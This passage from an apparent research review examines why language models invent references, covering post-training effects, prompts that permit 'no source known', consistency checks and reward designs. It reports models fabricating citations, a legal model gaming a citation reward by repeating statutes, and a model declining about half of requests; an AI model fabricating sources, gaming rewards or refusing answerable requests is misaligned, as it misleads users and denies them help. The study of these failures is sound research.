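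### What changes during post-training

Naboulsi's prompt experiment kept each model the same and changed the wording of the request. Another experiment in the same study followed three model families through post-training, using the same 900 questions and combining the answers to all four prompts. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated per-answer rate, corrected for false database matches, rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Without the correction, it rose from 4.5% to 49.8%. With the correction and the three extra checkpoints, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

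The next table shows when the change happened. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and preference optimization trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In the two Tülu families, the final training stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The citing shares are averages over the three families.

| Stage | Answers that cite anything | Odds of a fabrication, compared with base |
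|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 10.0 |
| Preference optimization | 80% | 17.1 |
| Final release | 80% | 17.0 |

Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, and the last stage added nothing. The share of answers that cite anything followed the same pattern, so the base models' low rate is again due in large part to how rarely they cite. Among answers with citations, the average number of citations also rose, from 1.3 at the start to 1.7 at the end.

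Yuefei Chen and colleagues made every model produce the same number of references, and under that condition instruction training made almost no difference to the accuracy of Qwen3-30B's titles. With five references per list, the base version got 57.1% of titles right and the instruction-trained version 55.2%. With fifteen, the figures were 32.5% and 34.4%.

That evidence comes from one pair of models, and a Qwen "base" model may not be typical. The larger Qwen base model in Naboulsi's study responded to a citation request much as post-trained models did. Other kinds of later training can also damage recall. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 got 10.9% of titles right in lists of fifteen, compared with 29.1% for the ordinary instruction-trained version.

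Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on obscure works. A model can rarely recall a source for either an obscure work or a non-existent one, so ignorance alone should lead to similar rates of fabrication for both. Naboulsi reasoned that rewarding a model for looking well sourced should increase fabrication most where a real source exists but the model can't recall it.

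The results did not support the prediction that each stage of training would raise the odds of fabrication more steeply for obscure works than for well-known ones. With twelve checkpoints, the rise was 9% steeper for obscure works, with a 95% interval from 2% less steep to 21% steeper. With fifteen, it was 7% less steep, with an interval from 14% less steep to 1% steeper. The second result is more informative because fifteen checkpoints gave an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, compared with 73% for twelve. It counts against the idea that training taught models to invent references selectively. A general habit of citing, learned from a crude reward, would not make the rise steeper for obscure works.

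### Whether a simple reward would favour these answers

To see what such a reward might favour, Naboulsi built a small preference model that scores an answer by the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues look, without checking whether the cited works exist. Naboulsi trained it on answers from the Tülu families and tested it on 3,600 pairs from OLMo 2, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final release. The preference model scored the final release's answer higher in 85.8% of the pairs.

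The number of citations explains nearly all of this preference. In the 904 pairs where both answers had the same number, the preference fell to 51.6%, with ties counted as half, which is close to chance. Naboulsi infers that plausible formatting, authors and venues add almost nothing.

The test is too weak to support that inference. Of the 904 pairs, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. The post-trained answer won 38 of the other 48, but those are too few to show how much a polished appearance matters when both answers cite sources. Naboulsi also built the preference model for the experiment, and no developer used it in training. The experiment shows that a reward which counts citations would favour post-trained answers, but not that these models were trained with one.

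### Signals inside the model that a citation is false

If a model's internal activity differs between real and invented citations, a developer might use the difference to catch the invented ones. Naboulsi looked for this difference with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activity. The model was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, compressed to fit the available hardware.

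A probe trained on general true and false statements distinguished new true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.947, where 0.5 is chance. On citations it scored 0.434, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A second probe, trained on real and fabricated citations, scored 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen. Question difficulty did not explain the result, since a probe for difficulty scored only 0.522.

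Naboulsi rules out reading the probe's result as evidence that the model "knows" its citation is false. The probe measures activity at the citation's tokens after the model has written them, so it may be picking up features of the text. Naser trained a classifier on the text alone, using clues such as the number of authors and the year, and it scored 0.876 at separating confirmed from unconfirmed citations. That score and the probe's come from different data and can't be compared closely, but the probe may detect little more than a careful reader could see in the text.

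Yuefei Chen and colleagues measured activity linked to citation errors in Qwen2.5-32B and then changed it. They trained separate probes for wrong authors, titles, venues, years and DOIs. Each probe scored 0.81 to 0.92 on its own field but was close to useless on the others, scoring 0.46 to 0.59. They then found small groups of neurons linked to errors in each field. Amplifying those neurons increased errors and suppressing them reduced errors, while disabling random neurons brought no such improvement. These neurons therefore contribute to the errors, at least in this model. Neither study found a general "this is false" signal that covers citations, so a detector built for false statements in general may miss citation errors.

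### Missing knowledge, reward or obedience

Missing knowledge is the simplest explanation of fabricated references, and it best explains which references are false. Models do worse on obscure works, recent works and the later entries in a long list, all of which they are less likely to have memorized. Niimi's citation counts fit this explanation, as does the near-equal accuracy of the two Qwen3 versions. Missing knowledge can also explain the effect of prompts, since a request for two references requires facts that the plain question did not and so exposes existing gaps in the model's knowledge.

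A model probably lacks a real reference nearly every time it invents one. But it could instead write that it has none, so the lack alone doesn't explain the invention. It also doesn't explain why invention rose so much between the base and final versions of the same model, since post-training is unlikely to have erased that many references.

According to the reward explanation, few of the people and programs that judge answers during post-training look up references. They rate an invented citation as highly as a real one, and either above no citation, so training makes both more likely. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests that give no credit for "I don't know". In Naboulsi's data, preference optimization after supervised fine-tuning raised the odds of fabrication by a further 70%. The surface-feature model shows that a simple reward could have this effect.

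Most of the rise came earlier, when the models were only imitating examples, which counts against this view. A defender can answer that the reward influenced the models through those examples, if people chose them for looking well sourced or if another model wrote them after being trained with a similar reward. Naboulsi's study can't test this because it did not vary the training data.

A model could learn to invent references just by learning to follow instructions, even if training never rewarded appearances. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model thousands of requests, each followed by an answer that does what the user asked. A model trained this way can always write two references when asked for two, even when it can't supply real ones. This explanation fits both the early rise and the strong effect of asking for citations. It also fits GPT-5.5, which almost always gives exactly 20 references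 when asked for 20. It fits less well with references that nobody requested, such as the 116 that GPT-4 gave in the study of attitudes to science, although a model could pick up that habit by imitating well-referenced examples.

Naboulsi's data can't distinguish between the last two explanations. Both predict that post-trained models will cite more than base models, that a request for citations will increase the effect, and that some of the extra citations will be false. The two causes also occur together in training. When a user asks for two sources and a judge prefers the answer that has them, the judge rewards both obedience and the appearance of scholarship. Controlling for length doesn't separate them, because a request for a long answer and a request for citations are both instructions.

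Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward could separate the two explanations. A researcher could train two copies of one fine-tuned checkpoint on the same requests, rewarding unchecked citations in only one copy and rewarding obedience to every other instruction equally in both. If the first copy invented more references even on questions that don't ask for any, the reward for looking sourced would have its own effect. If both copies invented references equally often whenever a user demanded sources, obedience would be enough to explain the effect of the tenant's prompt.

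## Prompts that allow the model to say it has no source

If models invent references because a prompt demands them, a prompt that allows the answer "I know of no source" should lead to fewer invented references. Naboulsi tested this with the experiment's fourth prompt, which adds a sentence telling the model to "say so plainly rather than guessing" if it isn't certain a source exists.

With that sentence, 31.9% of answers contained a citation, compared with 67.7% for the question alone. The share of answers with a fabricated reference also fell for every kind of question. The last column is calculated from the coefficients of Naboulsi's statistical model and covers only the post-trained checkpoints.

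| Questions about | Question alone | With permission to abstain | Odds of a fabrication, compared with the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16.2% | 11.4% | 0.68 |
| Obscure works | 29.4% | 8.2% | 0.12 |
| Works that do not exist | 55.0% | 13.9% | 0.09 |

Permission therefore helped most where the models were least likely to know a real source. It reduced fabrication in all three fields, and in law the rate fell from 17.9% to 7.7%. But some checkpoints responded far more than others. When Naboulsi let the effect vary between checkpoints, a difference of one standard deviation changed the odds of a fabrication by a factor of about 3.4.

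Naboulsi never added this permission to the prompt that demands two citations, so the experiment shows how permission affects answers to a plain question, but not whether it would cancel the effect of a demand.

### Two figures for abstention

Naboulsi gives two abstention rates that seem to conflict. The first, 41.24%, is the share of answers across all four prompts that contain no citation (17,670 of the 42,845 analyzed). It includes answers that explain something without giving a reference, and base-model answers that only repeat the prompt.

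Naboulsi reports the other rate only as "near zero" and doesn't define it. It can't be the rate of answers without citations, because 68.1% of the answers to the permission prompt had none. It may be the rate of answers with an explicit statement that the model knew of no source. If so, most of the answers without citations lacked that statement.

Naboulsi's main regression used all 42,845 answers and estimated the effect of permission. Naboulsi also reports that a robustness check on subsets of the answers could not estimate it. A logistic regression estimates how the odds of a fabrication differ between two groups. If nearly all the answers in one group have the same outcome, a huge range of odds ratios fits the data about equally well. In one of the subset checks, the interval for permission spanned ten orders of magnitude.

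### Other ways to word it

Naser asked models to list at least eight papers from memory, but to cite only papers they were confident existed. A model that is confident of only three papers can't follow both instructions.

Most of the ten models seem to have followed the demand for eight references from memory. If each model chose five papers from every supplied list, as instructed, the totals imply that eight of the models gave between six and ten references per answer from memory. More than half of the references from memory still failed Naser's strict check.

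By the same calculation, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave fewer than one reference per answer from memory. They may have cited only references they were confident of, or some of their answers may have been incomplete. Either way, most of their citations probably came from the supplied lists, which would help explain why these two models had the lowest failure rates. Naser did not test the request without the sentence about confidence, so nobody knows how many false references that sentence prevented.

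No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the same request for references with and without "cite only works you are sure exist" or "do not invent references". There is some evidence from other tasks. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, tried a system prompt that told models to respond "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. The models abstained more often, but did not answer significantly fewer of the answerable questions. Naboulsi describes an experiment by Ren and colleagues (2026) on science problems, in which prompts that allowed leading models to admit failure raised their abstention rate from 0% to 27.3%.

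General appeals for accuracy look less promising. Simhi and colleagues told models to be truthful and exact, but the models still gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly before. In *GhostCite*, asking the 13 models to reason step by step had no consistent effect on invalid references. An instruction such as "write 'no source known'" at least gives the model an acceptable alternative to inventing a reference.

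A user could also ask for a confidence score beside each reference. *LoVeC* (2025) prompts models for a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, but it also trains them to make those scores informative. A chatbot without this training will usually give a score too, but the score may be no more reliable than the reference. No published test appears to show how well such scores distinguish real references from invented ones in current chatbots.

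### The real references lost

A model that cites less may also leave out real references. Naboulsi does not report this loss, but the table gives rough estimates per 1,000 answers, based on the published shares.

| | Question alone | With permission to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cite something | 677 | 319 |
| Answers with a fabrication | 335 | 112 |
| Answers that cite without a known fabrication | 342 | 207 |

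When the prompt allowed the model to say it had no source, about 223 fewer answers contained a fabrication, but about 135 fewer had citations that seemed sound. The answers that still cited something were more reliable, since about 35% of them contained a fabrication, compared with about half before. But a third of the questions had no real source, so the model could not lose a sound citation on those. For questions about well-known subjects, the same permission would probably remove more sound citations and prevent fewer fabrications.

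Differences between models suggest that the loss of real references can be much greater. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the requests and fabricated a reference in 10.2% of its responses, so at most 37.7% named a real paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, fabricated a reference in 13.0% of its responses, and named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6%. For every 100 requests, Opus 4.8 therefore gave about three fewer fabrications and at least 38 fewer real papers than Sonnet 4.5.

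That comparison probably exaggerates the loss. Only 19.9% of Sonnet 4.5's responses were correct in every field, mostly because the model invented co-authors. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, and many of the passages may have had no right answer. The two models also differ in ways other than their willingness to decline, and no prompt in the study invited them to do so.

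Models can decline even when they know the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on questions they had answered "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answers to about a third of these questions.

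A model forced to guess does much worse on references than on questions with two possible answers, because a guessed title will almost never match a real article. Letting it say it has no source is therefore more useful for references, especially if the user can't check each one. A user who plans to look up every title may prefer a longer list with more false entries.

### Asking the model again

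A user can also question the model about a reference it has already given, rather than asking for caution in advance. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of doing this. They asked six models to each list five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for the exact titles. For GPT-4, 46.8% of the 1,000 titles had no match.

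The direct method asked the same model ten times whether the work existed and scored the share of "yes" answers. The indirect method asked who wrote it, three times in separate sessions, and scored how closely the lists of authors matched. The researchers borrowed the indirect method from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. A model that has learned about a real work should name the same authors each time, but it may name different ones for a work it invented.

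Both methods worked fairly well for GPT-4. The best direct question had an AUROC of 0.887 and the question about authors had one of 0.878, where 0.5 is chance. Asking about authors worked better than direct questions for the ChatGPT model of the time and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither method was effective for the smallest Llama 2. Combining the two worked best. Agrawal and colleagues still call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive".

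Asking the model about a reference works better in a new session than in the same chat. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) found that models often made false statements to support an earlier mistake, then identified those statements as false when asked about them separately. GPT-4, for example, claimed that 13 was a factor of 9,677 but rejected the claim when asked about it separately. In the original chat, the model is continuing text that already contains the invented reference, so it may be more likely to defend that reference.

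A user can also repeat the whole request and keep only the references that recur. In Naser's three runs, 88.9% of the recurring references were real, against 28.6% of the rest. The match rate also rose with the number of models that gave the same title, from 16.5% for one model to 87.4% for two and 95.6% for three or more.

These filters also discard real references, including the 28.6% of single-run references that matched a real work. Naser does not say whether the comparisons exclude papers that models chose from supplied lists. Those papers are real and would recur because every model saw them, so including them would make repetition look more reliable than it is for references from memory.

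The overlap between particular models is some evidence that Naser did include them. Of all the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano gave, 54% came from both, while most pairs of models shared 15% to 25%. Naser suggests that the two models agree because of shared training, but they seem to have cited mostly from the lists, which could also explain the overlap.

### When the same error comes back

Repetition works if the model strongly favours a real reference but spreads its invented ones over many possibilities. Suppose each run has a probability *p* of including a particular reference, independently of the other runs. The probability that it appears in at least two of three runs is

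$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

This test measures how likely the model is to produce a reference, not whether the work exists. A reference with *p* = 0.9 passes 97% of the time, whether it is well remembered or invented. An invented reference with *p* = 0.05 passes less than 1% of the time. At temperature 0, repeated runs are nearly identical, so the test is useless.

Agrawal and colleagues found an invented title that asking about authors failed to expose. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. All three times it was asked who wrote the book, it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. An invented title that closely resembles a famous one can lead to the same wrong answer every time.

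Stable errors are also common in answers to other kinds of question. Simhi and colleagues found that models were highly certain of 9% to 43% of their wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of confident errors persisted over ten repeated samples. Among confident answers, consistency was hardly better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.535 for one small model and 0.516 for another. Those tests deliberately looked at confident answers, the hardest case for consistency checks, so they don't contradict Naser's results for references in general.

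Different models can also make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

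Two models can easily agree on a wrong answer when a question has only a few fixed options, but they are very unlikely to invent the same article title by chance. They could still agree on a false reference if both had learned it from published papers that cite it. There is little sign of this so far. Topaz and colleagues gave models 50 passages that had each cited a fabricated reference when published, and the models' answers rarely resembled the fabricated reference.

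Statute sections are more like the fixed options. If housing law has a well-known section on deposits, several models might cite it for wear and tear even though it covers something else. So the tenant should trust agreement on a section number less than agreement on an article's title.

Disagreement may be more useful as a warning. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin use it this way in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* for quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad. Their system collects seven outputs from several model families and abstains from judging a quotation when the outputs disagree too much. They set the cut-off on one part of the data and keep a separate part for testing it.

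### The tenant's prompt, rewritten

This version of the tenant's demanding prompt still asks for sources, but allows the model to leave each place empty:

> Can my landlord keep my deposit to cover ordinary wear and tear? I rent in [place]. Answer the question, then list up to two legal sources. For each one, name the Act, and add the section only if you are certain of it. If you are not certain that a source exists, write "no source known" instead. You may write this for both.

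The evidence for these changes varies:

- **Permission to leave a place empty** has the best support, from Naboulsi's experiment. But that experiment added permission to a plain question on open-weight models, so its effect beside a request for sources is still a guess.
- **"Up to two" instead of "always"** has indirect support. Naboulsi found more fabrications when the prompt required at least two citations, and Yuefei Chen and colleagues found that shorter lists were more accurate. Neither study tested a maximum without a minimum.
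- **Making the section optional** has no direct test behind it. In the Thai court cases, the best models almost never invented a section but often cited different ones from the court, so this change may do more to prevent unsupportive citations than fabricated ones.
- **Removing the expert role** is untested for references. Expert roles have not reliably improved accuracy, however, so the tenant probably loses little by leaving the role out.
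- **Naming the place** is also untested, but the tenant needs it because housing law differs from place to place.

The prompt sets no length because the evidence on length is mixed. Naboulsi found more fabrications when a prompt asked for a long answer, but in the Phare tests, many models were worse at rejecting false stories when told to be brief.

The tenant can send this prompt three times, each in a new chat, and discard any section that appears only once. The tenant still needs to look up any section that appears every time, to check that it exists and covers wear and tear.

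## Training that rewards admitting a missing source

Permission to abstain helps only if someone puts it in the prompt. A developer could instead change how training scores answers, so that the model learns to leave out any reference that is probably false and the tenant doesn't have to ask.

### Why guessing wins under ordinary scoring

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever *q* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of scoring in nine of ten popular tests. The tenth uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

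In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a developer choosing on accuracy alone would pick the model that guesses more.

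The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a threshold *t*, the lowest confidence at which an answer is worth having. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is then

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q(1-t) - t(1-q)}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so answering is better than abstaining only above the threshold. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.) An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model does better to abstain. An answer with a 90% chance has an expected score of 0.6.

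### The same sums for a list of references

Suppose a prompt asks for five references. The model can produce two that each have a 95% chance of being real and three that each have a 20% chance. The table gives the expected reward for listing only the first two and for listing all five.

| Reward for each reference | Two references | All five |
|---|---|---|
| +1, real or not | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| +1 if real, 0 if false | 1.9 | 2.5 |
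| +1 if real, −1 if false | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Under the last rule, each of the two good references has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and each of the others has 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The model therefore scores highest on average by stopping at two. If errors in the references are independent, the short list contains a false reference about 10% of the time, and the full list contains one 99% of the time.

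The middle row shows that checking references is not enough. If a false reference costs nothing, the model still gains by filling the list.

A reward for following instructions can also outweigh the penalty. If training added 2 points for supplying all five references as requested, the full list would score 2.0 and the short one 1.8. A developer who wants the model to abstain therefore has to make sure that no other part of the reward adds more for a complete list than the penalty subtracts.

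### Teaching refusals by example

*R-Tuning* (2023) applied an early method, which used examples rather than penalties, to three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. According to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), the method finds training questions that the model answers wrongly, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. The R-Tuning models were more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered every question.

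The new labels fit only the model that produced them. A question that one model can't answer may be easy for another, so each model needs its own training set. A later comparison suggests that this method can teach a model to refuse more often without teaching it which questions to refuse.

### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *TruthRL*. They trained two small open-weight models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

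Suppose the model generates one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If training scores both as −1, neither is above average, and the model learns nothing from the pair. If abstaining scores 0, it scores higher than the wrong answer and becomes more likely. A right answer still scores higher than abstaining, so on questions the model can sometimes answer, training makes abstaining less likely.

Wei and colleagues also built their own version of R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right. The table shows closed-book results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

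| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The R-Tuning and TruthRL models abstained about equally often. The answers the R-Tuning model did give were no more reliable than the untrained model's, so it must have withheld right and wrong answers at about the same rate. The TruthRL model withheld mostly wrong answers.

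TruthRL reduced the share of questions that both models answered correctly. Llama's share was 1.1 percentage points lower than with prompting alone, and 5.7 points lower than when the same training effort went into rewarding only right answers. The drop was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which got 18.6% of questions right with TruthRL, 22.7% with prompting and 28.6% with the reward for right answers only. But its wrong answers fell to 12.9% with TruthRL, from 61.4% with prompting and 70.6% with the other reward.

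Each of these questions has one short answer, which the model either gives or declines to give. A request for five references requires five such decisions in one response, which Wei and colleagues did not test. They also made the reward for a correct answer equal to the penalty for a wrong one, so the model scores better on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is low for a lawyer who has to rely on every citation.

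### Confidence scores instead of refusals

Training can also teach a model to put an honest probability on each answer and leave the decision to the reader. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and that result. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, the expected reward is

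$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2$$

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. For a reference with a 20% chance of being real, stating 20% earns 0.04 on average, while stating 95% earns −0.52.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained with the usual reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the usual reward.

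On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the usual reward. Requests for references would also differ from the training questions, so 0.21 is the better guide to how well the method might work on them. With a gap of that size, a reference marked "80% sure" could be real only about 60% of the time.

This reward also doesn't stop the model from inventing references. The highest expected reward is *p*², which is above zero even for a poor guess, so a model would still supply a doubtful reference with a low confidence score. That helps only if the reader sees the score and acts on it. *KARL* (2026), which reviews this line of research, notes that methods without an explicit way to abstain often leave hallucination rates high. Work on the scores continues in *RL-ARC* (2026), which trains models to state confidence in their reasoning as well as in the answer.

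A separate score for each entry would be the most useful for a list of references. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, where they train a 4-billion-parameter model to flag individual steps in a mathematical solution. The steps were not labeled right or wrong, so the model had to learn from the final result alone. Flagging steps improved the ratio of right to wrong content by 0.183 on a logarithmic scale, far less than the 0.806 gained by declining whole answers. References might be easier, because a program can look up each one separately and one false entry does not make the next one false.

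### Thresholds stated in the prompt

Different users need different confidence thresholds. Someone compiling a reading list may accept a reference with a 60% chance of being real, but a lawyer will not. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the threshold in the question ("Answer only if you are > *t* confident"), followed by the penalty for a wrong answer.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four then-frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They expressed the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. By the formula, this means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right when the prompt set a threshold of 75%, and fewer than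 90% when it set one of 90%.

Training a model to follow a stated threshold proved difficult. Wu and colleagues put a random threshold in every training prompt and penalized wrong answers to match. The model abstained more overall, but its abstention rate did not change with the stated threshold. It abstained too much even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the step in GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation after subtracting the group's average score. Suppose the model generates eight responses to a question, six abstentions and two wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.25, so each wrong answer is 0.75 below it. With a penalty of 9, each is 6.75 below. The standard deviation is also nine times as large, so both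 come to −1.73 after the division and the harsher penalty makes no difference. The size of the penalty affects the result only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues left out the division, which exposed a second problem. The penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training. To prevent this, they scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds by a common factor, which leaves the best decision unchanged, and they phased in the scaling.

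With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to abstain more often when the stated target was higher. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate over eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The tests covered mathematics, science and short factual questions, and none asked for references.

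### Rewards based on citations

A reward can also depend on the citations themselves, most crudely by counting them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

Most of that fall came from answers being cut off and had little to do with legal knowledge. The reward for length led the model to fill its 256-token limit before it reached the final "yes" or "no", so only 10.9% of the answers contained a readable verdict, down from 90.0%.

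Sahoo and Shenk changed the training reward, which Naboulsi said was necessary to show that rewards cause fabrication. Their experiment shows that rewarding citations produces more of them. But they rewarded three features at once, and they did not look up the cases, so the number of invented ones is unknown. They checked only whether the citations had a plausible form. Every case name they extracted after training passed, so this check would not have caught any invented cases.

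Two studies by another group checked the statutes that models cited against a database of real ones. In the first, *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025), Yinghao Hu, Gan and colleagues built about 16,000 question-and-answer pairs on Chinese law, using real provisions to correct or guide answers written by GPT-4-turbo. They fine-tuned a model on these pairs, then trained it to prefer the correct answers to its own. Each later round used only the questions on which the model still invented statutes.

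The trained model did better than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, but only 38.4% of the statutes it cited passed the check. The check is strict, requiring the right name, number and wording, so many of the failures may be misquotations of real provisions. Because the preferred answers contained citations, the training taught the model what the law says rather than when to admit ignorance. One risk of this approach is that fine-tuning on facts new to a model can lower hallucination at first and raise it later, according to evidence cited by Kalai and colleagues.

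For the second study, Yinghao Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, turned the check into a reward equal to the share of statute citations that passed. They trained a fine-tuned model further in two ways. In one, they kept the reward on throughout, and in the other, they switched it off when it stopped improving results on a separate set of questions and returned to the best saved version of the model.

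| Training | Citations that passed | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | Score for applying the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 54.2% | 3.18 | 1.21 | 0.667 |
| Reward always on | 93.4% | 12.46 | 4.87 | 0.669 |
| Reward switched off in time | 76.1% | 4.27 | 1.48 | 0.681 |

The model reached a pass rate of 93.4% largely by repeating citations, so the figure overstates how well it avoids inventing them. An answer that cites two real statutes and three invented ones has a pass rate of 40%. If it cites each real statute five times, 10 of its 13 citations pass, or 77%, even though the three invented ones remain.

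Before this training, an average of about 1.5 citations per answer failed the check. If the same number still failed among the average of 12.46 citations per answer after training, about 88% would pass. By this rough calculation, repetition could account for most of the rise from 54.2% to 93.4%, and fewer invented statutes could account for the rest.

Counting each distinct statute once would remove the incentive to repeat citations, but an answer with no citations would still score zero, the same as one whose citations are all invented. A model would gain 0.2 on average by citing one statute with a 20% chance of being right, and nothing by admitting that it has no source. The reward would therefore still encourage guessing, even though it checks citations.

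### Rewards for models with documents to cite

Most other citation rewards apply to models that have search results or supplied documents. Those citations are much easier to check, because the program only has to compare each one with what the model received.

- *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) gives up to 0.5 points for citing only the laws supplied in the prompt, and up to 1 more for citing the right ones.
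- *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) gives 5 points for a correct citation and deducts 10 for a citation number that matches no supplied passage.
- *InternReviewer &amp; InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains systems to write and answer peer reviews, applies a penalty of 1 to the entire run if a single reference is missing from the search logs.
- *ATTRICITE* (2026) removes the choice altogether. Its model must pick a paper that a search has already returned, and earns a reward for picking the one the original author cited.

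The penalty on a whole run targets the per-answer rate. In the five-reference example, giving the full list would incur this penalty 99% of the time. The deduction of 10 for each bad citation targets individual citations.

All four designs deal with whether a source exists or was available, and all except the penalty for peer reviews also reward choosing the right source. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for long research reports, also uses another model to judge whether the cited text supports each claim fully, partly or not at all. A claim that needs a citation but has none scores zero on this measure, the same as a claim whose citation doesn't support it, so the measure gives no credit for leaving out a bad citation. The system also scores precision, which may discourage bad citations.

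The methods that most clearly reward abstaining have mostly been tested on short questions, while those tested on references mostly reward good citations rather than admitting that a source is missing. No published experiment appears to have trained a closed-book model to answer "no source known" for individual references and then counted how many references it invented and how many real ones it stopped giving.

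### What OpenAI states and what models do

OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, according to the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at the company. OpenAI also says on its web page about the research that hallucinations are not inevitable, because "language models can abstain when uncertain".

The ranking rules out scoring that treats silence and error alike, but it doesn't set the size of the penalty for an error. Penalties of 0.1 and 9 both fit it. With a penalty of 0.1, a model should name any reference with more than a 9% chance of being real, while with a penalty of 9 it should stay silent below 90%. Two developers could adopt the same ranking and release models that behave very differently when asked for a source.

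Among the released models in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the requests, while nearly all the others hardly ever declined. This difference could come from how developers penalise errors, but the test could not show its cause.

### Too many refusals

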